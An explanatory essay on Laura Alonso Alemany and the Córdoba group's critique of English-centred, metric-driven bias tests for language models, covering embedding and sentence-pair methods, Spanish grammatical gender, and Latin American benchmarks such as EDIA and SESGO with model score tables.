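# Laura Alonso Alemany's critique of English-centred, metric-driven tests of bias in language models

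## Who is Laura Alonso Alemany, and how is bias in language models usually measured?

Laura Alonso Alemany is a computational linguist at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina. She also works with Fundación Vía Libre, a non-profit from the same city that works on technology and civil rights. She and colleagues from both institutions study bias in language models, by which they mean errors that systematically affect some social groups more than others and lead to unfair outcomes.

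Alonso Alemany and her colleagues argue that most tests for bias in language models suit the places where they were made and few others. Computer scientists in well-funded northern laboratories build the tests, mostly in English and about gender and race. The tests transfer poorly to Spanish, which has a different grammar, and to Latin American societies, where nationality and social status matter a great deal. She and her colleagues want people who know discrimination through research, work or their own lives to decide what the tests should measure.

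### Career and the Córdoba group

Alonso Alemany trained as a linguist and has helped build the kind of system she critiques. She took a degree in general linguistics at the Universitat de Barcelona in 1999 and a doctorate in computational linguistics there in 2005, with a thesis on automatic text summarisation. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she has been a professor at Córdoba's faculty of mathematics, astronomy and physics since 2005, and was a technical leader at the company Machinalis from 2010 to 2016, working on machine translation and question answering. In 2022 she and three other researchers presented RoBERTuito, a language model for Spanish social media trained on more than 500 million tweets.

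She states her own views most plainly in a chapter for general readers in Ferrante, Alonso Alemany and colleagues' *¿Aprendizaje automágico?* (2022), an Argentine introduction to machine learning. One of the chapter's headings is "Si es sistemático no es error, es sesgo" ("If it is systematic, it is not an error but a bias"). Her examples include Google's translation service, which turned the English words "doctor" and "nurse", neither of which specifies gender, into a male doctor and a female nurse in Spanish. She also describes how people who talk to a speech recogniser learn to replace their own variety of Spanish with one that the machine handles, and may come to think of their own speech as backward or of themselves as inept.

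In the chapter, she explains that fairness metrics can show precisely whether a system's predictions treat a group differently, provided somebody has already identified the group. In the second example, the speech recogniser, nobody quite knows who the group is. It could be people from certain regions or social classes, people with high or low voices, or people with a neurological condition. She proposes including more points of view among the people who design a system, since people who share a bias cannot see it.

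She makes the same case in *Now that you are concerned about AI*, a talk for the Goethe-Institut given when ChatGPT was new. She discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm wrongly flagged families as likely frauds, and most of the errors affected people with dual nationality or low incomes. She says the metrics that reveal such patterns are very easy to apply. She also rejects the defence that the data are to blame, because choosing and representing data already involves political decisions. In *Inteligencia artificial: los algoritmos también discriminan*, in the Córdoba newspaper La Voz, she instead emphasises that society is racist, so real data contain racism, and systems that look for patterns find racist ones. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies. Bias that comes from society has to be corrected deliberately, while if it comes from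 developers' choices, other developers might choose better.

Her closest collaborators are Luciana Benotti, who also researches and teaches at the university, and Beatriz Busaniche, the president of Vía Libre. Before it turned to artificial intelligence, the foundation was best known for campaigning against electronic voting in Argentina.

Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues posted the first version of the group's main paper, *A tool to overcome technical barriers for bias assessment*, on July 14, 2022, with seven authors. They proposed a tool to help people without technical skills look for bias in word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words. By the revision of March 28, 2023, the paper had thirteen authors and a new title that began *A methodology to characterize bias*. It now covered language models as well, and the proposed tool had become a working prototype called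 EDIA (Estereotipos y Discriminación en Inteligencia Artificial). Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues followed it with a shorter account at a 2023 workshop, *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science*, whose title sums up the programme.

EDIA received outside support from feminist and open-source organisations. The A+ Alliance's *Prototype* describes it as a joint project of Vía Libre and the university, focused specifically on Latin America. The alliance's later notice, *E.D.I.A.*, lists the project in the cohort of its feminist AI network and reports that Mozilla's Data Futures Lab chose it as one of five projects to fund in 2024.

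### The test for word embeddings

Two kinds of test form the background to the critique. The older kind examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which the word occurs. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists, so the list for "nurse" is close to the list for "doctor" and far from the list for "gravel".

To measure closeness, researchers treat each list as an arrow that starts at zero and compare the directions of the arrows. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

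cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions on the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and each arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its list's squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

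In their 2016 paper *Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker?*, Tolga Bolukbasi and four colleagues turned this into a test of gender bias. Alonso Alemany and colleagues describe three steps in the procedure. First, the tester defines a bias space, a scale between two opposed ideas such as feminine and masculine or old and young, with a list of words for each end. Next, the tester picks some words of interest, such as job titles, and measures how close each is to either end. Finally, the tester acts on the result, usually by altering the embedding to weaken the association.

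Real embeddings often use hundreds of numbers per word, but this invented example uses two. The feminine list holds "she" (0, 4) and "woman" (2, 4), which average to (1, 4). The masculine list holds "he" (4, −1) and "man" (4, 1), which average to (4, 0). Subtracting the masculine average from the feminine one gives (−3, 4), an arrow of length 5 that points from masculine to feminine. The cosine between this arrow and any other word gives that word's place on the scale.

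| Word of interest (invented numbers) | Product with (−3, 4) | Length of the word's arrow | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (3, 4) | −9 + 16 = 7 | 5 | 7 / (5 × 5) = 0.28 |
| window (4, 3) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 5 | 0 |
| leader (12, 5) | −36 + 20 = −16 | 13 | −16 / (13 × 5) = −0.25 |

"Nurse" leans feminine, "leader" leans masculine and "window" leans neither way. The group found the same leanings for "nurse" and "leader" in a real English embedding.

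These scores depend on the four words that define the ends. If the tester had used only "she" and "he", the arrow would be (−4, 5) and "window" would drop to −0.03, slightly on the masculine side. With only "woman" and "man", the arrow would be (−2, 3), "window" would rise to 0.06, on the feminine side, and "nurse" would climb from 0.25 to 0.33, all without any change to the embedding. The shifts are small because the example is tidy, but this kind of test always depends on its word lists, which is why Alonso Alemany and colleagues care so much about who writes them. They adopt Maria Antoniak and David Mimno's 2021 argument that the hand-picked words matter more than any part of the procedure a computer can automate. Testers often borrow their lists from earlier studies or translate them from English, and the group's comparison of English and Spanish lists suggests that translation alone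 can move words along the scale.

Even so, the group adapted the method to Spanish and made it the core of their own tool, reasoning that a social worker can understand and challenge a scale with a list of words at each end.

This type of embedding is limited because it gives each word only one position, whatever the word means in a given sentence. The Spanish word "banco" can mean a bank or a bench, and its single list of numbers blends the two meanings. Because only words have positions, the embedding has none for a prejudice that takes a whole sentence to express.

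### The test for language models

Language models take context into account, so they need another kind of test. A tester can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. If the sentence with the higher probability expresses a stereotype (a fixed generalisation about a social group that ignores differences among its members), researchers say that the model "prefers" the stereotype, without implying that it has an opinion.

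The sentences come in minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in the group they name or only in whether they express a stereotype. An example is "Women can't read maps" and "Men can't read maps." Because everything else stays the same, a difference in probability should come from the group.

The best-known collection is *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models). Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote its 1,508 sentence pairs, and five other workers checked each pair. All the workers had to be in the United States. In each pair, one sentence is about a group historically disadvantaged in that country and the other is about a contrasting, advantaged group. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's nine types of bias as race or colour, gender, sexual orientation,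 religion, age, nationality, disability, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. The benchmark therefore covers nationality and socioeconomic status, but it reflects American crowdworkers' views of them.

The designers had in mind masked language models, such as BERT and its Spanish counterpart BETO, which learn by guessing hidden words. A masked model does not produce the probability of a whole sentence directly, so the tester hides one word at a time and notes the probability the model gives to the original word. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the sentence's score. CrowS-Pairs hides only the words that both sentences share, because a frequently used group name would otherwise raise its sentence's score. If the sentence about women gets −14.2 and the one about men −15.0 (invented figures again), the first score is higher and the pair counts as a preference for the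 stereotype, just as it would if the scores were −14.9 and −15.0.

The final score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence. If the model prefers that sentence in 62 of 100 pairs, the score is 62%. A neutral score is 50%, because a model with no leaning should prefer each kind of sentence about equally often. A score of 38% would also be a departure from neutral, because the model would be preferring the less stereotyped sentence in most pairs.

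A model that chose at random would score between 40% and 60% on 100 pairs about 19 times out of 20, so a score of 62% is probably a real leaning, while 55% may well be luck. On all 1,508 pairs, that range narrows to roughly 47.5% to 52.5%. An overall score can also hide opposite leanings on different topics. If a model prefers the stereotype in 40 of 50 pairs about gender but in only 10 of 50 pairs about nationality, its overall score is (40 + 10) / 100, or 50%, the same as that of a model with no leaning on either topic.

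Alonso Alemany has both worked on this kind of test and criticised it. She is the second of 23 authors on *Your Stereotypical Mileage May Vary* (Fort et al., 2024), which presents an international project that extended a French version of CrowS-Pairs to seven more languages, adding 11,139 pairs. In every language, the models tested favoured the stereotyped sentences in most categories. The paper also describes how hard it is to compare the results across languages and contexts. Her critique is therefore about who writes the minimal pairs and for which society, rather than about the use of minimal pairs as such.

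### How researchers test chat models now

Both tests date from before chat models became dominant. They need access to a model's internal numbers, either the lists of numbers that represent words or the model's probabilities, but the companies behind chat models often let outsiders see only the finished answer. A chatbot's reply to a real question is also closer to the harm people worry about than the probability it gives to a ready-made sentence.

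One newer method is to ask a model questions that can't be answered from the text it is given. A tester might give it a short text in which an Argentine and a Bolivian rent rooms in a house, then ask which of them fell behind with the rent. The right reply is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that keeps naming the Bolivian is relying on a stereotype, and the tester can count how often it does so. Robles, Bernal and colleagues use ambiguous prompts of this sort in *SESGO* to compare models in English and in Latin American Spanish.

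Other testers look at free text. Agencia SINC's *Una IA para vigilar a otra IA* describes a platform that a team from the company NeuralTrust and the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona is developing to measure ten types of bias in chatbots' answers and correct them before the user sees them. Free text can also be used for demonstrations that need no equipment. In the newspaper El Litoral's *Cómo los prejuicios de la inteligencia artificial profundizan los sesgos sociales*, Busaniche describes a course in Córdoba where Vía Libre asked an AI system for career advice. The suggestions changed with the family's income, and those for young people from poorer homes included bricklaying and police work, jobs that can put lives at risk. To turn this demonstration into a measurement, someone would have to repeat the question many times, change only the income, and decide which careers count as worse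 advice.

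## Why do bias tests made for English go wrong in Spanish?

Every Spanish noun is either masculine or feminine, and the articles and adjectives around it change form to match. English has only remnants of such a system, mainly its pronouns and a few pairs like "actor" and "actress". The usual tests were developed in English, where a job title such as "nurse" leaves the person's gender open, but most Spanish job titles indicate it.

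### Sixteen words in two languages

In the papers' central example, Alonso Alemany and colleagues took 16 English words and measured whether each was closer to a feminine list ("woman, girl, she, mother, daughter, feminine") or to a matching masculine one. They then translated the words and both lists and repeated the measurement in a Spanish embedding. Eight words were closer to the feminine list in English but only five in Spanish, because "nurse", "care" and "wash" were now closer to the masculine list.

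Spanish has two words for "nurse", "enfermera" for a woman and "enfermero" for a man, and the translated list used "enfermero". The Spanish score therefore reflects the position of a word for a male nurse, which was always likely to fall on the masculine side, whereas the English score reflects how closely the embedding ties nursing to women.

The other two words are harder to explain. Their usual translations are the verbs "cuidar" and "lavar", and Spanish infinitives have no gender. The English words are also nouns, so their positions blend uses that Spanish keeps apart. The two embeddings also come from different texts. The English one is Bolukbasi's, trained on Google News, while the group credits the Spanish one to José Cañete and colleagues, the makers of BETO. If the Spanish texts discuss washing in different settings, "wash" could move even if neither grammar nor Spanish-speaking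 society had any effect. The movement could also be due to chance. If each of three words were equally likely to move either way, all three would move in the same direction one time in four.

The example shows that a translated list can give a different result, and that the translator's choice matters for "nurse". It doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from language, texts or society. Newer studies face the same difficulty. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), a stereotype audit across several languages, acknowledges that its texts are not translations of one another, which limits how far a difference can be attributed to language alone. Robles and colleagues remove part of the problem by giving the same models equivalent prompts in English and Spanish.

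### Why a table is feminine

In Spanish, "mesa" (table) is feminine, so a speaker says "la mesa redonda" (the round table) and not "el mesa redondo". The gender only determines which forms go with the noun, and nobody thinks of tables as women. Which gender a noun has is largely arbitrary. The word for "sun" is masculine and the word for "moon" is feminine in Spanish, and German has them the other way round.

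Word embeddings reflect grammatical gender because they depend on neighbouring words. "La" and "una" come before both "mesa" and "mujer" (woman), so these two words share contexts that "mesa" and "hombre" (man) do not. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019) shows the effect in Italian and German, where nouns of the same gender are closer together.

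In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) came much closer to isolating grammar than the 16 words did. They trained embeddings on translated film and television subtitles, with 5,700 matching documents each in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, so the content was nearly the same in every language. They then compared the stereotype linking men with careers and women with family to the purely grammatical link between male words and masculine nouns.

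In Spanish the stereotype scored 0.13, indistinguishable from chance, and the grammatical link scored 2.38. When the researchers compared only masculine nouns, the stereotype score dropped to 0.01. They also reduced every word in the subtitles to its dictionary form, which strips out most gender marking, and the grammatical scores fell below 0.2. This drop is the best evidence that grammar was responsible. The absence of the stereotype in Spanish is less certain because each collection had under three million words, although the English collection was about as small and did show the stereotype.

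### Three changes to the word lists

Alonso Alemany and colleagues kept Bolukbasi's method but rewrote the word lists. They define the ends of the scale with nouns such as "madre" (mother) and "hijo" (son) as well as pronouns, because Spanish pronouns are less frequent and are used differently. "Es enfermera" means "She is a nurse" but has no word for "she", and "su" can mean "his" or "her".

As words of interest, the group looks for words that don't specify a man or a woman: verbs, adverbs, abstract nouns, collective nouns, and adjectives with a single form, such as those ending in "-ble". A tester could use "cuidar" (to care for) or "amable" (kind). The nouns work less well because they still have grammatical gender. "Enfermería" (nursing) is feminine and "liderazgo" (leadership) is masculine, though neither refers to a person. Given what McCurdy and Serbetçi found, a tester who saw "liderazgo"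 lean masculine could not tell whether the cause was a stereotype or grammar.

A test with only neutral words would also leave out most Spanish nouns and adjectives, including most job titles. The group compares the masculine and feminine forms of these words as a pair. "Enfermera" leans much more strongly feminine than "enfermero" leans masculine, while "mujer" and "hombre" lean about equally in their respective directions.

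The reasoning is that gender should push the two forms equally far in opposite directions, so any imbalance must come from something else. Suppose "enfermera" scored 0.40 and "enfermero" −0.10 (invented figures). Gender would account for 0.25 in each direction, and the remaining shift of 0.15 towards the feminine end, shared by both words, would indicate a stereotype about nursing.

The imbalance might not be about nursing, though. Spanish speakers traditionally use the masculine for mixed groups, so "los enfermeros" can include women, and this alone could bring "enfermero" closer to the middle. "Mujer" and "hombre" are a poor control for this. They belong to the translated lists that defined the ends of the scale in the 16-word example, and if the group used those lists here too, it measured the two words on a scale that those words helped define. A better control would be a job that people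 associate with men, such as "ingeniera" and "ingeniero" (engineer). If the feminine form leaned further there too, the imbalance would be weak evidence of a stereotype about nurses.

### Removing grammar with geometry

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tackled the same problem by changing how they measured gender. They derived one direction in the embedding for the meaning of gender, using pairs such as "mujer" and "hombre", and another for grammatical gender, using about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. The grammatical direction correctly predicted a Spanish noun's gender 92% of the time.

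The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, so they overlapped. To remove the overlap, the researchers subtracted it:

cleaned direction = meaning direction − (meaning direction · grammar direction) × grammar direction

Both arrows on the right have length 1, and the cleaned direction is at right angles to the grammar direction. In an example with invented numbers, the grammar direction is (1, 0) and the meaning direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so the cleaned direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

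| Word (invented numbers) | Cosine before cleaning | Cosine after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| mesa (5, 0) | 0.60 | 0 |
| enfermera (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| enfermero (−12, −5) | −0.86 | −0.38 |

"Mesa" drops to zero, while the two words for nurses stay on opposite sides, at unequal distances from zero. In the real Spanish embedding, most inanimate nouns in the researchers' sample were also close to zero on the cleaned scale. Feminine job titles leaned further towards the feminine end than masculine ones did towards the masculine end, a statistically significant difference across 58 occupations. The pattern in "enfermera" and "enfermero" is therefore real, but at least part of it is probably common to job titles in general.

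Zhou and colleagues also scored each Spanish job as a pair and compared the results with English. In this comparison, "nurse" leaned toward the same gender in both languages, but "chef" did not, and the overall rank correlation was 0.45. The apparent change in "nurse" among the 16 words therefore seems to come from the translation. This supports the Argentine group's warning about method, but gives no reason to think Spanish texts associate nursing with women less than English texts do.

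Alonso Alemany and colleagues object that the extra geometry shuts out people without technical training. They have a point, since a social worker can hardly check a direction that a program found from 6,000 nouns. But their own tool already hides cosines from its users and could hide a subtraction too. They report no comparison of accuracy, so it is unclear whether carefully chosen word lists remove the effect of grammar as well as the geometry does.

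*Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (Xiao and Li, 2026) makes the choice less stark. It extends the approach to BETO and other models in which the numbers representing a word depend on the sentence it appears in. Xiao and Li placed thousands of inanimate Spanish and French nouns in neutral template sentences and in sentences from Wikipedia, then tried three ways of finding the grammatical gender direction. The best was to average the masculine nouns, average the feminine nouns and take the difference.

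Their main score runs from 0 to about 1. A method scores higher when it removes the gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns but keeps the difference between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" (actress). Averaging scored 0.87, and Zhou and colleagues' technique scored 0.58. Testers can build an ordinary bias space the same way, so someone who understands a scale from "she" words to "he" words could understand one from "mesa" (table) words to "libro" (book) words. The score does not measure whether the cleaned positions match stereotypes that people hold.

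### Agreement in sentence tests

Tests that use whole sentences have a different problem, because other words in a Spanish sentence can reveal the gender of the missing one. The group's tool lets users leave a blank in a sentence and see the probability BETO gives each word that might fill it. In English, a tester could compare "mother" and "father" in "My ____ is a nurse." But in the Spanish sentence "Mi ____ es enfermera", "enfermera" describes a woman. A model that had learned Spanish grammar but no stereotypes would still rank "madre" above "padre", and would do the reverse if the sentence used "enfermero". "Mi ____ trabaja en enfermería" ("My ____ works in nursing") is a fairer test, since no other word has to agree with the missing one.

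de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022), in *BERTIN*, met this difficulty when they looked for bias in their own Spanish model and noted that agreement gives hints outside the blank. They also found that the model completed "I am late, I have to ____ the bus" with "coger". That is the normal verb in Spain, but in most of Latin America it means "to have sex". Whoever translates a test has to choose a variety of Spanish as well as a gender.

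Agreement can also undermine the scoring of minimal pairs. "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers" share three words. In Spanish they become "Las mujeres son malas conductoras" and "Los hombres son malos conductores", which share only "son" (are). CrowS-Pairs scores only shared words, so it would leave the rest of each sentence unscored, apart from any word fragments that happened to match.

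Testers can use agreement to detect bias by moving the blank to a word that shows gender. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (2023) describes a test for Slavic languages in which testers give a system a stereotypical sentence and check whether its prediction is grammatically masculine or feminine. A Spanish version might be "Lloro con facilidad y estoy ____" ("I cry easily and I am ____"). Both "cansada" and "cansado" mean "tired", but the first implies that the speaker is a woman and the second a man. This test would be impossible in English because its adjectives have no such endings.

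### Measuring gender in Spanish text

The same distinction between people and things matters when researchers count words in the text that models learn from. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to find the nouns and pronouns in Spanish sentences, decide which referred to people, and label their grammatical gender. On 100 sentences the researchers had labelled by hand, it got 89% of the words right.

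In one sample of 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament, the model found nearly equal numbers of masculine and feminine words (3,531 and 3,131). Among words for people, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones 541 to 136, or about 4:1. Across four collections, this ratio ranged from roughly 4:1 to 6:1. The published version of *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (2025) added five collections in Valencian.

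The researchers set aside words like "mesa" before they calculate the ratio, so Xiao and Li's complaint that this work confuses grammatical gender with the gender of people seems unfair. The treatment of the masculine plural is a more serious weakness. The researchers count "doctores" as male even when the group includes women, on the grounds that naming both genders is now the preferred form. Anyone who considers the masculine plural neutral would get a lower ratio. The English versions of the same texts had ratios between about 1:1 and 3.5:1, but these came from counting 18 words such as "he" and "girls", so the figures don't show that the Spanish texts are more biased.

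Other work tests what models write about men and women. Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez (2023), in *MarIA and BETO are sexist*, studied older, BERT-like Spanish models. *From Body to Mind* (2026) covers 20 Spanish generative models, using sentence templates that prompt each model for adjectives about men and women. When a template already names a man or a woman, the adjective's grammatical agreement adds no information about gender, so the tester can concentrate on what the adjectives mean.

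## Can a fixed benchmark show whether a model is biased in Latin America?

A tester who has dealt with Spanish grammar still has to decide which stereotypes to test and how to interpret the score. Alonso Alemany and colleagues argue that researchers study too narrow a range of biases for Latin America, and that bias scores are a poor guide to discrimination in any language. A benchmark full of Latin American stereotypes would resolve the first objection, but the second would apply to it as much as to CrowS-Pairs.

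### Which biases researchers study

Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2022) observe in *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing* that most published work is about gender and race in English, while nationality, power and social status deeply affect the Global South. Maina, Alonso Alemany and colleagues (2024) repeated this criticism for the wider readership of the magazine Communications of the ACM in *Exploring Stereotypes and Biases in Language Technologies in Latin America*. They add that most research relies on the Global North's languages and its idea of social bias.

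English benchmarks have sections on nationality and socioeconomic status, but *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary* (Fort, Alonso Alemany and colleagues, 2024) notes that they include some nationalities too often, omit others, and leave out political affiliation. Stereotypes also differ from place to place. Robles and colleagues give the example of migrants. In the United States, stereotypes about Latin American migrants concern illegal border crossing and poor English. In Colombia and Peru, people accuse Venezuelan migrants of taking jobs, raising crime and overusing public services. Americans also tend to see Latin Americans as a single group, and a test that groups them together can't reveal whether a model treats a Venezuelan worse than a Colombian.

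The best count of how much American content carries over comes from Spain, not Latin America. In *ESBBQ and CABBQ*, Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) adapted the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), an English benchmark of questions like the one about the unpaid rent. Each question has an ambiguous version, where the right answer is "unknown", and a version with enough information to answer. To find out which stereotypes exist in Spain, the researchers consulted research, news reports and blogs by members of the groups concerned, and ran a public survey that produced 289 distinct stereotypes.

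They then went through BBQ's 234 templates, which are short texts with gaps for the names of groups. They kept 145 unchanged, changed the target group in 68 and removed 21 as irrelevant to Spain. They left most templates unchanged for gender (28 of 29), age (23 of 25) and socioeconomic status (22 of 25), but few for nationality (6 of 25), religion (5 of 25) and race or ethnicity (4 of 30).

This is direct evidence that an English test can fail to transfer, and it supports the Argentine group's view on nationality. It supports their view on social status less, because prejudices about poor people seem to be much the same in the United States and Spain. Race is well studied, as they say, but hardly any of the resulting test material was usable in Spain without changes. A similar count for Argentina or Peru might differ. Most respondents to the Spanish survey also belonged to majority groups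 and may not know every stereotype that minorities face.

### The case against bias scores

*Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2023) collects other researchers' arguments against relying on metrics. One is Antoniak and Mimno's finding that bias scores from word embeddings are very sensitive to the word lists used to compute them. A list can mislead if it reduces a group to a traditional category, if researchers borrowed it from an older dataset without checking the labels, or if it includes a rare word, which can land in an odd place in the embedding because the program saw it in so few contexts.

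The result of a bias test also depends on the metric. Alonso Alemany and colleagues cite Pablo Badilla and colleagues (2020), who compared several bias metrics for embeddings and found that they agreed only on tests of gender bias in English. Two metrics might therefore give opposite results for nationality bias in Spanish.

For tests made of sentence pairs, the group relies on *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), in which Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs. They found that it is often unclear what the benchmarks measure. Some pairs are also faulty. One contrasts "white" with "ill", which are not alternatives. Another contrasts "a wedding of two women" with "a wedding of a man and a woman", which differ in several words, any of which could affect the score.

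Fort and colleagues tried to repair the pairs that differed in more than one word. In English they fixed 272 of 275, for instance by changing the weddings to "a lesbian wedding" and "a straight wedding". In French they fixed only 171 of 252, and grammar was the obstacle in 75 of the 81 failures. Repairs are harder in French because articles and adjectives change with the noun, so they would probably be harder in Spanish too. The faults may not affect the overall score much, however. The French CrowS-Pairs paper had earlier reported that correcting about 150 faulty sentences had no significant effect on the results.

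Alonso Alemany and colleagues say that a lower score does not reliably go with less discrimination in use. If it did, faults like these would be tolerable. They cite Shengyu Jia and colleagues (2020), but that paper is weak evidence for the claim because it is about a technique for stopping models from exaggerating the gender imbalances in their training data. Their other citation is more relevant. They report that Flavien Prost and colleagues (2019) found that overly simple corrections to embeddings made a system's decisions less fair.

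The claim seems to be right, although the citation is wrong. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues cite four papers, including one by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), for the conclusion that bias scores from embeddings, or from the probabilities of hidden words and paired sentences, may be only weakly related to bias in the tasks people use models for.

This criticism applies mainly to the older tests. BBQ and the tests based on it give the model a task and score its answers, and Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues chose this design partly for that reason. The gap between test and use is smaller, but picking one of three answers is still fairly different from sorting grant applications in a public office.

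### "In addition to" or "instead of"

The group's papers are inconsistent about whether a qualitative exploration of bias should supplement or replace metrics. The abstract of the main paper's 2023 revision proposes it "in addition to a metric-based approach". The introduction to the same paper proposes it "instead of a metric-based approach", and the workshop paper also uses "instead of".

If exploration supplements metrics, a benchmark score is useful but incomplete evidence. A public office could use the benchmark to compare two models or check whether a correction had worked, while people who know about discrimination decided what to include and looked for what it had missed. If exploration replaces metrics, the office would have an expert's description of each model but no common scale, so it would struggle to tell whether next year's version was any better.

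The "instead of" wording does not fit well with the rest of the group's work. EDIA itself places words by cosine similarity. The main paper ends with plans for a wider set of metrics and for a repository of word and sentence lists that would partly automate the diagnosis of bias. Alonso Alemany also helped to build the multilingual CrowS-Pairs. *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2026) reports that Córdoba researchers have since collected 4,789 stereotype associations from 15 countries.

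A more charitable reading is that the group cares about the order of the work. In the workshop paper, experts explore a model, revise their word lists until the lists capture the bias they have in mind, and only then settle on a final version to use on other models. The result is close to a benchmark, but the group rejects starting with a benchmark that somebody else made.

On this view, a fixed benchmark is better at finding bias than at ruling it out. If a model keeps choosing the Bolivian as the tenant who didn't pay, that is evidence of bias, but passing a test that never mentions Bolivians doesn't show how the model treats them.

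### An American benchmark in Argentine Spanish

The obvious response is to build better benchmarks. For the multilingual CrowS-Pairs, Fort and colleagues had native speakers translate the sentences from English, adapting names, foods and places where necessary. The translators all had at least a master's degree in linguistics, language technology or translation, and a second person checked each sentence. The Argentine version has 1,509 pairs.

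Some sentences had no equivalent, including one that depends on the Ku Klux Klan, which the team could not adapt to any other country. Others changed their subject. "Mexicans love to cook tacos" became a sentence about "los negros" who love eating stew, so a stereotype about nationality turned into one about colour. Because the team started from existing sentences, the method is better at finding Argentine versions of foreign stereotypes than stereotypes that only Argentines hold.

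On the Argentine pairs, BETO scored 52.9 and two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, scored 55.5 and 56.1. A score of 50 is neutral, and chance alone could produce 52.5 on this many pairs, so BETO's score is barely outside the range of chance. Someone who saw only that score might think Argentine users had little to worry about.

Ivetta, Maina and Benotti (2025), in *Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases*, show why that conclusion would be hasty. They ran the same pairs through two generative models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and reported each type of bias separately. Race, nationality and gender had some of the lowest average scores across all nine languages, while sexual orientation and disability had the highest. In Argentine Spanish, however, socioeconomic status had the highest score.

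One of these pairs is a good example of adaptation. In the English version, a woman lives in either a slum or a villa, and the conclusion is that she won't have nice plants to show. In Argentina a "villa" is a shantytown, and the rich live in a "country", a gated estate. The Argentine pair therefore contrasts "una villa" with "un country". Leaving "villa" untranslated would have reversed the stereotype.

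Ivetta and colleagues compare their result with Argentina's *Mapa nacional de la discriminación* (2022), a survey in which 21% of respondents had experienced discrimination because of poverty. The agreement is encouraging but loose, since poverty came third in the survey. The sample is also small. The nine versions of the benchmark contain 1,740 socioeconomic pairs in total, or roughly 190 each, so a model with no leaning could easily score 43% or 57% by chance.

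The scoring method may also distort the results. Ivetta and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the words in a sentence, including the words that name the group, which the original CrowS-Pairs leaves out of its score. "Villa", used here to mean a shantytown, also occurs in many Spanish place names, so a model might give the sentence containing it a higher probability simply because the word was more common in its training data. The reanalysis is good evidence for reporting results by topic, but weaker evidence for any particular ranking of the topics.

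### Benchmarks written for the region

Robles and colleagues, who are mostly based in Colombia, wrote much of SESGO from scratch. They collected sayings that express a prejudice, such as "Indio comido, indio ido" (roughly, an Indigenous person eats your food and leaves), and invented everyday situations in which somebody might use them. For prejudice against migrants, they drew on 35 recurring themes in hostile social media posts. They also adapted questions from BBQ where the stereotype made sense in Latin America. This gave them 4,156 prompts:

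| Topic | Written for the region | Adapted from BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Racism | 744 | 574 |
| Gender | 18 | 666 |
| Xenophobia | 1,344 | 0 |
| Classism | 408 | 402 |

The team judged gender stereotypes similar enough across Western societies to translate almost all of them, but found nothing they could use in BBQ's material on nationality. The Spanish team's findings were similar.

SESGO's score combines how often a model is wrong with whom its errors hurt:

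score = ± √((1 − accuracy)² + (T − O)²)

T is the share of answers that wrongly disadvantage the group that suffers discrimination, and O is the share that wrongly disadvantage the other group. The score is positive when the errors mostly hurt the first group, and a perfect model scores 0. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, while 25% of its answers wrongly blame a Venezuelan and 5% wrongly blame a Colombian. Its score is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.36. If the errors were split evenly, the score would still be 0.30.

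A model that makes many errors but has no leaning can therefore look almost as biased as one that leans heavily. This weakness matters because Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues found that more accurate models often relied more on stereotypes, and a combined score can hide this pattern. Robles and colleagues do, however, plot accuracy and the direction of the errors separately for each model's overall result.

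These are the scores on the ambiguous prompts. (The paper seems to have swapped the captions of its two tables of scores, so the figures here follow its text.)

| Model | Gender | Racism | Classism | Xenophobia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.514 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.037 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.285 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.206 | −0.085 | 0.200 | 0.431 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.087 | −0.224 |
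| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.510 | 0.530 | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3.1 Lexi Uncensored | 0.390 | 0.524 | 0.595 | 0.907 |

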